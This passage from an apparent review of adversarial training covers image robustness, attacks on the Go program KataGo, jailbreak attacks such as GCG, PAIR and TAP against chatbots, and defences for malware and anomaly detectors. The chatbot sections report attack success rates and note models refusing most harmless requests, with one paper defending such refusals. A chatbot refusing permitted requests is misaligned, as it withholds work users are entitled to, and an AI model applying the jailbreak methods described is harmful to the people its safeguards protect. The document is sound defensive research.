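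Several training methods gave more robustness to unseen attacks than the trend predicts. Hypersphere embedding, which makes a network classify by the direction of its internal representation rather than its length, had 53.8% robust accuracy under the training attack and 46.2% under the unseen ones. The second figure is about 16 points above the trend and higher than that of the 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, which was much more robust to the training attack. MMA training, which adapts the size of the training perturbation to each image, was nearly 11 points above the trend. Adaptive smoothing, another way of combining a normal and a robust network, was 9 points above it and had the highest overall score in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking. The penalty on variation by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also raised robustness to unseen attacks, although it lowered robustness to the training attack.

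Network design also affects robustness on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the single step that cuts an image into patches at the start of a network with a few convolutional layers. Together with adjustments to the training procedure, this improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and even more so to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The billion-parameter model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* exceeded the previous best results of ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks. These gains are all against ℓp attacks, where robustness carries over most easily.

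The large gains from hypersphere embedding and adaptive smoothing would matter more if they held for spatial and perceptual attacks, but they call for caution. Those attacks follow gradients, and Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST that a network can resist the attack it was trained on while masking the gradients that other types of attack follow. An unusually high score against unseen attacks could also come from gradient masking. Testing each method with attacks adapted to it would show whether it does.

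## Adversarial training in a Go program and in language models

A norm limits how much an image attack can change a picture, but an opponent in a board game can play any legal move, and a chatbot's user can type anything. Adversarial training works for these systems much as it does for images, except that the trainers cannot specify the set of allowed perturbations that the min-max objective requires, so they train on whatever attacks they can find. The evidence in this section concerns adversarial training, not defensive distillation.

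### KataGo and the ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 64 visits, recent versions already play better than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

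In 2023, Wang and colleagues published an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe until the attacker captured it. A person in KataGo's place could have captured the small group first.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied whether training could remove this weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because the program is far stronger than people and the attacker has a limited number of legal moves each turn. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. Each attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of the program.

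### Old attackers and new ones

KataGo's developer started adversarial training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games began from hand-written ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, using no search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it.

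Tseng and colleagues also ran their own, more intensive version for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program on a mix of 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. With at least 16 visits, the program usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. The final program lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against.

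They then trained new attackers against the defended programs. The compute column gives each attacker's total training compute as a share of the compute used to train the program it faced. The last three columns give the attacker's win rate against the program at different amounts of search. The May 2023 row is an earlier result by Wang and colleagues.

| Defended program | New attacker | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
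|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring attack | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | next attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
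| After nine rounds | ring attack that begins by passing | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The threat model allows an attacker to use any legal strategy, so these defeats count as breaks within the defense's stated scope, whereas rotations are outside the scope of an ℓ∞-trained image network.

All but one of the new attackers used some form of the ring, varying its size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to answer one version can answer practically all of them, but the program seems to have learned each version more or less separately. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs.

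In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to adapt an older attacker to the May network. The adapted attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

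Training the attackers in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 spent on the defences. Patching a known weakness therefore takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to patch it in advance also has to spend the compute to find it. Still, every attacker in the table took far less compute than training a strong Go program from scratch, which requires more than 20,000 GPU-days.

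The repeated rounds made attacks harder. The two separately trained attackers won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, and their progress had stalled. But this is weak evidence that the program is safe at high visit counts, because the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its winning strategy. The next attacker in the series won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

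Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the convolutional design of KataGo's network caused the weakness, since convolutions process an image or board in small patches. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, without adversarial training. An attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never lose games by misjudging rings.

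### The cost in ordinary play

In Go, playing well and being hard to exploit do not conflict in principle, because perfect play would achieve both. But after the nine rounds of adversarial training, the program was 107 points weaker on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength, than the version it started from. The earlier version beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The new version was still far stronger than any human.

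The share of adversarial games acts much like the weight in TRADES. In preliminary tests, Tseng and colleagues found that using 80% or less self-play data often greatly weakened ordinary play, while using 95% or more slowed progress against the attacker. Adversarial training may not account for all of the 107 points, because they also switched off several of KataGo's usual training settings for simplicity. KataGo's own training used far fewer adversarial positions, and its May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the one from December 2023, though five more months of ordinary training could hide a small loss of strength.

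A later study found that the choice of attacker matters just as much for other learning agents. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes tests of six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The researchers listed the 5% of attackers that did the most damage to each defence, and the six lists had little in common. A defence can therefore look strong against a fixed set of attackers merely because the set includes none that work well against it.

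### Text classifiers

The language experiments most like those on images use classifiers, where every message has a correct answer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as spotting spam or judging film reviews. The attacker could add a short string of text to a message but could not change the original text. The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose the string.

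In each round, they made 200 new attacked messages against the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. After more training brought it below 5%, they changed the attack.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
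| GCG, string at the end | GCG with twice as many search steps | protection held at all sizes |
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, a weaker attack that needs no gradients | protection held at all sizes |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | large models kept most of their protection, small ones often little |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the beginning | no size was reliably protected |
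| Random strings | GCG | success against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%, and large models gained less |

Moving the string to the beginning of the message did more damage than switching to a different search method. The models may have learned to discount text at the end of a message. The result for strings at the beginning comes from a single run of each model, because that test took a lot of compute.

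Accuracy on clean messages usually stayed level or improved, a better result than most image classifiers achieve. The threat model may explain the difference. Robust image networks have to stop using fragile features, whereas a string added to an email leaves the original message unchanged, so ignoring the string should not reduce accuracy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also tested spam filters, so neither study provides much evidence about chatbots.

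Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used by attackers and defenders. For any given model size, doubling both sides' computation favoured the attacker. However, larger models were harder to attack, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

### How trainers attack a chatbot during training

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. Adversarial training usually aims to make the model refuse a harmful request, or offer a safe alternative, however the user words it. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) says this is harder than for images because the range of possible inputs is vast and because the model produces its answer one piece at a time, so an answer that starts well can still end badly.

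Trainers can alter a request at three points on its way through the model. The first is the text itself, which is what a real attacker changes, but searching for harmful wordings means trying many candidates for each training example. The second is the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each word or piece of a word. Numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. The third is the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its inner layers, and training there goes by the name of latent adversarial training. In outline, training on embeddings solves

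$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,\,e(x)+\delta,\,\text{refusal}\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,e(u),\,\text{helpful answer}\big)\Big]$$

where e(x) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request x and u is an ordinary request. The inner search looks for the small change δ that makes a refusal least likely. The second term keeps the model useful. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, the harmful requests come from a public test collection called HarmBench and the ordinary ones from a large set of chat conversations.

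This formula again includes a norm, but the norm limits only the training attack. Completely rewriting a request moves its embeddings much further than ε, and most small changes to an embedding don't correspond to any word. Any test of an embedding-trained model on real text therefore tests whether protection against small embedding changes carries over to changes in wording.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed latent training for failures that developers have not foreseen. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses distributional adversarial training to widen the coverage in another way. This method generates many new harmful requests with a diffusion model and perturbs the embeddings of each one, so that training covers different wordings and small changes around them.

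### Attacks held out of training

Another approach trains an attacking language model and a defending one against each other, as in the nine rounds of Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports how often four attacks succeeded before and after such training, called AdvGame, and compares it with another defence, Self-RedTeam. Only AdvGame's own attacker was part of the training. Of the other three attacks, PAIR and TAP produce readable requests, whereas GCG searches for strings that need not make sense.

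| Model | AdvGame's own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The success rates of PAIR and TAP fell by about four fifths, as did that of the attacker used in training, while GCG's fell by about three fifths. The researchers had aimed their defence at readable requests, so PAIR and TAP were new attacks of the kind it targeted. Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame against GCG and much worse against everything else, so a comparison on GCG alone would have ranked Self-RedTeam higher.

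The attacker used in training also affects which attacks a model resists. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, without fixed templates, and found that a model trained against it resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed templates.

Resisting a held-out attack is weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models. An ℓ∞ budget defines all the allowed changes to an image, but no one can say what fraction of possible text attacks PAIR, TAP and GCG represent. These three attacks were also public before the AdvGame experiments, whereas the attackers that beat the defended versions of KataGo were trained specifically to beat them. The AdvGame researchers ran the three attacks directly on the trained model, which is a stronger test than reusing old prompts, but they did not design a new attack around its weaknesses. *Information Theoretic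 Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as often failing under novel attack strategies.

### Harmless requests refused

A chatbot's attack success rate means little without a count of the harmless requests it refuses. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. By contrast, an image classifier that gives every picture the same label has low robust accuracy, because it gets most of them wrong.

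*CHASE* includes such a count on XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that contain alarming words or themes. The adversarially trained model answered more than 60% of requests in the factual categories but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or safe subjects framed as games or stories. It answered six of the 25 requests with figurative language (a typical one would be how to kill time at an airport).

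The CHASE researchers argue that this drawback is part of the defence, because attackers often use fictional framing. Accepting it is reasonable for some products but a poor choice for a novelist's writing assistant. The drawback also suggests that the model learned to react more to the framing than to the content, so an attack without that framing would not trigger the reaction.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) gives even higher refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful. A model with latent adversarial training refused 99.6% of them. The paper's own method, which trains on abstract character traits without examples of harm, refused 97.3%. On six collections of harmful requests that it had not trained on, that method reduced the average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6%. A model that refuses 97.3% of harmless requests is barely distinguishing them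 from harmful ones, though the researchers present that rate as better calibration. The two refusal rates compare the methods, but measuring how many refusals the training added would require the same model's rate before training.

Trainers can adjust the trade-off by deciding when to stop pushing for refusals. Some versions of embedding training ignore the safety loss once it is low enough, so that the model doesn't refuse too readily. Removing this cut-off improved robustness in distributional adversarial training. The in-context learning study kept the cut-off, with settings chosen to preserve more usefulness, and measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained chatbot's answers to an older chatbot's.

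General benchmarks can easily miss excessive refusals. A test of school mathematics or general knowledge contains few questions that sound dangerous, so a model could keep its full score while refusing most requests that mention a weapon in a story. *Latent Personality Alignment* describes its method as fully preserving utility, yet the same model refused nearly everything in OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal counts can also mislead, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out, because a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests even if it would comply a few words later.

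## Why defences built for labelled classes do not carry over to anomaly detectors

In the founding papers, Szegedy, Goodfellow, Papernot, Mądry and their colleagues demonstrated adversarial training and defensive distillation on problems with many classes, such as the ten digits of MNIST. People sometimes describe both methods as defences for binary classifiers, which choose between two answers, but security researchers applied them to such problems only later, for example to decide whether a program is malware.

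Adversarial training needs the correct label for each altered image, and defensive distillation needs a teacher model that learned from labels. Later variants need fewer labels but still depend on classes. For example, the second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels, but it compares class probabilities.

Adversarial training and defensive distillation run into different difficulties with malware classifiers and anomaly detectors. A malware classifier is trained on labelled examples from two classes, while a typical anomaly detector has only normal examples and no classes.

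### Soft labels with two classes

With ten classes, the soft label for a badly written 7 also includes probabilities for the nine other digits, so the student learns that this 7 looks somewhat like a 1 and very little like an 8. If the only classes are "malware" and "harmless", the teacher might give a program 0.9 and 0.1. These must sum to 1, so the second number adds no information.

*Subclass Distillation* (2020) explains that the information in an ordinary label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the information about how the teacher generalises grows in proportion to the number of classes. Going from ten classes to two reduces an ordinary label from 3.3 bits to 1, and a soft label from nine independent numbers to one. The paper therefore trains the teacher to divide each class into subclasses, and trains the student on the subclass probabilities too. *On the Efficiency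 of Subclass Knowledge Distillation in Classification Tasks* (2021) uses subclasses that people have already identified, and *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024) recovers subclasses from the teacher's internal representations without retraining the teacher.

These papers are about making students more accurate, not defending them. Papernot and colleagues did argue that the extra information in soft labels protects the student, an argument that is weaker with two classes. But gradient masking, not this extra information, stopped the early attacks, and it works with two classes just as it does with ten.

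### Malware classifiers

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested both defences on networks that classify Android apps as harmless or malicious. The DREBIN data set they used has 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, each described by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units and varied the share of malware in the training batches.

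An attacker who alters malware must keep it working. Grosse and colleagues therefore let the attacker add up to 20 features but not remove any. The attacker can change only the manifest, the file where an app declares its components and permissions. Their attack is a version of JSMA, the saliency map attack that Papernot and colleagues had used on images. At each step, it adds the feature that most raises the classifier's estimated probability that the app is harmless.

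| Malware in training batches | Accuracy | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% | 63.08% |
| 40% | 96.60% | 8.13% | 3.19% | 64.01% |
| 50% | 95.93% | 6.37% | 3.96% | 69.35% |

Attack success is the share of previously detected malware that evades detection after the changes. The network in the first row detected about 90% of malware without an attack and about 33% with one.

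Distillation reduced attack success against the malware networks to around 40%, and to 38.5% at best. Grosse and colleagues compared this unfavourably with the roughly 5% that Papernot and colleagues had reported for images, but the image figure comes from a temperature of 100. According to the later version of the malware study, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), the malware networks used a temperature of 10 because temperatures above 25 badly damaged their accuracy. At a temperature of 10, JSMA's success rate on images had been lower than the malware figure on MNIST and higher on CIFAR-10. The malware networks therefore differed mainly in being unable to tolerate higher temperatures, and the researchers could not tell whether the yes-or-no features or the imbalance between the classes was responsible.

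Even at the low temperature, distillation reduced accuracy more than it had on images, to between 93% and 95%. That is below all three networks in the table, and below the 95.7% that a program would score by calling every app harmless. The distilled networks also missed a much larger share of malware, even without an attack. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps in training, the share of harmless apps flagged rose from 4% to 6.4%, or about 3,000 more false alarms on the full data set. This is the clearest evidence that distillation can seriously harm clean performance, although it comes from one data set.

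The improvement under attack also comes partly from how attack successes are counted. Malware that the distilled network misses without an attack no longer counts as a success, and such malware was probably the easiest to disguise. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because at the 40% setting the distilled network would have had to miss more than 46% of unaltered malware to catch fewer altered samples than the original network did.

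The attack raises a more serious doubt because it follows derivatives of the softmax probabilities, which distillation can mask. The 2016 paper appeared a month before Carlini and Wagner published a way around this masking. The 2017 version acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the defence might evade it, but does not test such an attack. An attack of this kind easily defeated distillation on MNIST, so the 38.5% should be treated as the minimum an attacker could achieve.

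Grosse and colleagues tested only a small amount of adversarial training. They made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial malware samples once, against the finished network, then trained it for one more pass on a batch of these samples and harmless apps. With 100 samples and the 30% setting, they reported that attack success fell from 73% to 67%. But their table gives 63% for that network before retraining, which would mean the attack became more successful. With 250 samples, attack success rose to as much as 79% at the 30% and 40% settings. At the 50% setting, it fell from 69% to 68%.

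In the 2017 version, Grosse and colleagues suggest that too many adversarial samples make the network overfit to one style of change, and they warn that the defence works only against styles used in training. The image experiments support this, but the malware study did not test it because it used only one attack. Grosse and colleagues also recommended repeating the attack throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues do, but did not do this in their study.

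### Intrusion detectors and unfamiliar attacks

An intrusion detector watches network traffic for signs of an attack. *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Debicha, Dricot and colleagues, 2021) trained one on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of connection records with 41 features each. The paper merged the four kinds of attack in NSL-KDD into one class, "anomaly", and called the rest "normal". Despite the "anomaly" label, the detector is an ordinary two-class classifier, and 47% of its training records are labelled as attacks.

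The network classified 99.61% of unmodified records correctly. FGSM lowered that to 14.13%, while PGD and a similar multi-step attack lowered it to 8.85%. Normal records make up 53% of the test set, so disguising every intrusion as normal traffic would have lowered accuracy only to about 53%. To reach 8.85%, the attacks must also have turned at least five in six normal records into false alarms. The attacks changed the numbers in each record directly, and Debicha and colleagues describe no check that real traffic could produce the result, so a real intruder might do less well.

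They then mixed PGD examples into the training data, in shares from 30% to 90%. This improved robustness to PGD, and training with larger perturbations improved it further up to a point, but a strong enough attack still reduced accuracy considerably. The share of adversarial examples mattered at only one of the perturbation sizes used in training. Accuracy on unmodified traffic fell slightly, which supports the claim that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The experiment did not test protection against other attacks, because PGD generated both the training and the test examples.

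*TAD*, a later paper by Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), discusses that omission as a "blind-spot problem", in which a classifier may have no protection against attack families missing from its training. They consider this a particular concern for intrusion detection, where much of the danger comes from attacks nobody has seen before. They also describe work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who adapted distillation to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found it effective, with no loss on ordinary traffic. Debicha and colleagues doubt that it would withstand strong attacks, given how Carlini and Wagner broke the original.

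*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) collects results suggesting that retraining helps in some two-class problems and fails in others. Two of these results concern classifiers that detect the domain names malware generates to contact its operators. An attack called DeepDGA generates such names with a neural network. Adding its names to the training data improved detection of malware families that the classifier had never seen. CharBot, a much cruder attack, changes two random characters in a legitimate domain name. After retraining on CharBot's output, the best classifier still caught only about 55% of its names at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This may be because the altered names look too much like legitimate ones, and labels help little when the classes overlap.

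### How a reconstruction detector works

Labelled attacks are often unavailable. A factory may have years of sensor readings from normal operation but no record of the fault its operators fear most. Anomaly detection in the narrower sense (one-class or novelty detection) therefore learns from normal data alone.

Many such detectors use an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder E compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training adjusts both so that normal inputs come back with as little error as possible. The size of the error serves as the anomaly score:

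$$A(x)=\big\|x-D(E(x))\big\|$$

The list is too short to hold everything about an arbitrary input, so the autoencoder has to rely on what normal inputs have in common. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) gives the example of an autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 8. It reproduces a new 8 well. Given a 3, it tends to produce something closer to an 8, and the detector flags the 3 as an anomaly because the output differs so much from the input.

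The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold. Operators commonly set the threshold by scoring normal inputs kept out of training and accepting a small share of false alarms. This procedure requires no anomalies or labels. *Universal Data Anomaly Detection via Inverse Generative Adversary Network* (2020) points out that it works less well when normal and anomalous data overlap so much that a well-trained autoencoder reconstructs both equally well.

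### Two directions of attack

An attacker can raise the score of a normal input until the detector flags it, or lower the score of an anomaly until the detector lets it pass. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, write both as a single version of PGD that follows the score instead of the classification loss:

$$x^{t+1}=x^t+y\,\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x A(x^t)\big)$$

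Here y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly, α is the step size, and the total change must stay within the budget.

Suppose a detector has one sensor, which normally reads about 20, and its autoencoder has learned to output 20.0 for any input. The score is then the reading's distance from 20. The detector flags scores above 1.0, and the attacker can shift a reading by 0.3. A normal reading of 20.7 scores 0.7. The attacker can raise it to 21.0, but that scores only 1.0, so there is no false alarm. An anomalous reading of 21.2 scores 1.2, so the detector flags it. If the attacker lowers it to 20.9, the score drops to 0.9 and the detector misses the anomaly.

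Attackers can benefit from either raising or lowering anomaly scores. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that false alarms can put a system out of service, while missed cases let an attacker do what the system should prevent. Fraudsters typically want their transactions to go unnoticed. Grosse and colleagues studied only attacks that disguise malware, reasoning that the honest author of a harmless app has no reason to make it look malicious. The usual danger in security is therefore that an attacker lowers the score of an anomaly.

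### What training on normal data can rehearse

Adversarial training on normal data covers the other direction. Nobody has to label the examples, because they are all normal and all ought to have low scores. The natural objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{normal}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}A_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner search raises the anomaly score of a normal input as far as the budget allows, and training then lowers it. This protects against false alarms, but it doesn't train the detector on anomalies whose scores an attacker has lowered, because the training data contains no anomalies.

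Adversarial training may even make those attacks easier. An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would minimise this objective, but it would give every input a score of 0 and never flag anything. The short list in the middle prevents perfect copying, but the objective doesn't penalise getting closer to it. In the sensor example, suppose normal readings run from 19.3 to 20.7. With a budget of 0.3, the autoencoder is trained to give low scores everywhere from 19.0 to 21.0, which includes the disguised anomaly at 20.9.

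With examples of both normal and anomalous readings, training could counter attacks that hide anomalies and attacks that cause false alarms. It still could not make a detector with only this one sensor robust, because a reading of 20.9 might be a normal 20.7 that was raised or an anomalous 21.2 that was lowered. Suppose a second sensor measures pressure, which is 5 in normal operation and 7 during the fault. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to rely on pressure, where a shift of 0.3 makes little difference. An autoencoder trained only on normal data cannot learn that pressure is the better reading for detecting the fault.

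### Distillation without classes

Defensive distillation is even harder to carry over to an autoencoder, which outputs a reconstruction of its input instead of class probabilities. There is no softmax for the temperature to act on, and there are no other classes whose probabilities a soft label could record. One could train a student to copy the teacher's reconstructions, but this would leave out the temperature step that made gradients vanish in classifiers.

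A designer could force a probability out of the score, for example with

$$P(\text{anomaly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A(x)-\tau)/T}}$$

where τ is the threshold. For a normal reading with a score of 0.7 and a threshold of 1.0, this gives 0.43 at T = 1 and 0.496 at T = 20. A student could learn from such numbers. But they contain nothing that the score did not, and they put inputs in the same order at every temperature. If the softened output did hide its gradient, an attacker could follow the gradient of A(x) instead, much as Carlini and Wagner went back to the logits.

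### Why a different threshold is not a defence

Since the disguised anomaly passed with a score of 0.9, the operator might lower the threshold to 0.8.

| Reading | Score | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | passes | passes |
| Normal, raised by the attacker | 1.0 | passes | false alarm |
| Anomaly | 1.2 | flagged | flagged |
| Anomaly, lowered by the attacker | 0.9 | missed | flagged |

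The lower threshold catches the disguised anomaly but lets the attacker set off a false alarm. Even without an attack, it also flags any ordinary reading that scores between 0.8 and 1.0. No threshold gets all four rows right, because the second row requires a threshold of at least 1.0 and the fourth requires one below 0.9. The two unaltered scores are 0.5 apart, so an attacker who can move each of them by 0.3 can reverse their order. A defence has to widen that gap or reduce how far the attacker can move a score.

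The malware networks show the same trade-off on real data, although it came from the mix of training examples rather than a threshold. When Grosse and colleagues raised the share of malware in training from 10% to 50%, their network went from missing 950 malicious apps in the data set to missing about 350, but from flagging 400 harmless apps to flagging nearly 4,900.

Researchers often judge detectors by AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input. In the sensor example, the attack lowers the anomaly's score from 1.2 to 0.9 and raises the normal input's score from 0.7 to 1.0, so the anomaly ends up with the lower score. An attacker who can shift both kinds of score this way can push AUROC below 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

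### What researchers in the field report

Specialists in anomaly detection describe the same mismatch. In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) studied autoencoders that monitor an industrial test plant, where an attacker would try to disguise physical attacks as normal operation. They wrote that published defences are "often not applicable to unsupervised anomaly detection models". Mirzaei and colleagues wrote that adversarial training was "primarily developed for multi-class and labeled setups", and attributed the weakness of existing detectors to the lack of anomalies in their training data.

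*Can't Boil This Frog*, a study of poisoning attacks on industrial detectors, argues that the extensive research on attacks against image and malware classifiers has little relevance to models that predict the state of a physical system. A 2023 review, *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, found little research on defences for autoencoders.

Most of these researchers were introducing their own methods, so they had some reason to find the existing ones inadequate. Two of the statements are also weaker than they may sound. "Often not applicable" allows for exceptions, and *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, which tested several leading defences on novelty detectors, called them "sub-optimal" rather than useless. The missing half of the training data is stronger evidence for a mismatch than these verdicts, and anyone can check it.

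### Supplying the anomalies

If the obstacle is that the training data lacks anomalies, a designer can add some. The label y is then known for every training example, so adversarial training can perturb the examples as an attacker would, raising the scores of normal ones and lowering the scores of anomalous ones. Mirzaei and colleagues take this approach, treating the mismatch as a gap in the data rather than a reason to give up on adversarial training for detectors.

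The malware and intrusion classifiers are the simplest version of this idea, trained on large numbers of real, labelled anomalies. Their drawback is that the detector learns to recognise the anomalies it was given, when its original purpose was to notice the ones nobody had thought of. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors for adversarial inputs, similarly notes that detectors trained on known attacks may fail against new ones, which is why some designers use only clean data. For an anomaly detector trained on two groups, both the anomaly and the way an attacker disguises it may be unlike anything in training.

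When real anomalies are scarce, designers can use unrelated data as anomalies, such as photographs of animals for a detector that inspects machine parts. Mirzaei and colleagues note that removing borrowed images that are in fact normal is expensive, and that the detector may become biased towards the anomalies it was trained on. They add that suitable data may be hard to find at all in fields such as medical imaging.

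Mirzaei and colleagues instead make pseudo-anomalies by distorting the normal data, for example by cutting an image into pieces and shuffling them. This needs no outside data, and the distorted images resemble normal ones in style, which earlier work had found makes them more useful for training. But if a distortion is too mild, the image still counts as normal, and training on it teaches the detector to reject something it should accept. They therefore filter the distorted images before using them, with the help of a classifier that learns to recognise which distortion an image has undergone. Training this classifier needs no manual labelling, because the distortion applied to each image is already known.

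## Tests of adversarially trained anomaly detectors

Adversarial training can teach a detector trained only on normal data to avoid false alarms, but the training includes no disguised anomalies. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024) applied this method to an autoencoder used to detect intruders in a water distribution system.

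### A water system

The data come from BATADAL, a simulated water network that researchers built for a competition between attack detectors. Flatscher and colleagues trained one copy of the autoencoder on attack-free readings in the usual way and another with the loss

$$\|x-D(E(x^*))\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|E(x^*)-E(x)\|_2^2$$

where x\* is a copy of the normal reading x that PGD has altered. The first term asks the autoencoder to rebuild the original reading from the altered one. The second asks the encoder to compress both into nearly the same list of numbers. Salehi and colleagues had proposed this kind of training in *ARAE* (2021) and reported that it forced attackers to make larger changes.

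Of the 2,089 test samples, 407 record an attack on the water system. The simulated intruder had full knowledge of the detector and used PGD to lower the scores of those 407. In separate runs, the intruder could change all 51 features of a sample or only the most influential 37, 25, 13 or 1. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to evade detection, divided by the number of features, and the share of samples that the intruder failed to disguise.

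| Features under the intruder's control | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, adversarially trained | Failed attempts, ordinary | Failed attempts, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.01229 | 0.02154 | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| 37 | 0.01138 | 0.00820 | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| 25 | 0.00688 | 0.01069 | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| 13 | 0.00180 | 0.02100 | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 60.9% | 58.2% |

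Adversarial training raised the necessary change by 75% when all features were available, but lowered it by 28% with 37 features. The intruder also failed less often against the adversarially trained detector in four of the five settings, although the paper's conclusion counts three. Flatscher and colleagues conclude that the trained detector is not certain to be safer in practice. Training did not measurably reduce performance on clean data. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, went from 0.668 to 0.678, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

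The two measures can disagree because the first averages only over successful attempts. If training lets the intruder disguise samples that it couldn't before, those samples probably need large changes and raise the average, even though the detector has become weaker. With one feature, the average change was almost zero, so the detector would probably have missed most of the "disguised" samples without any changes.

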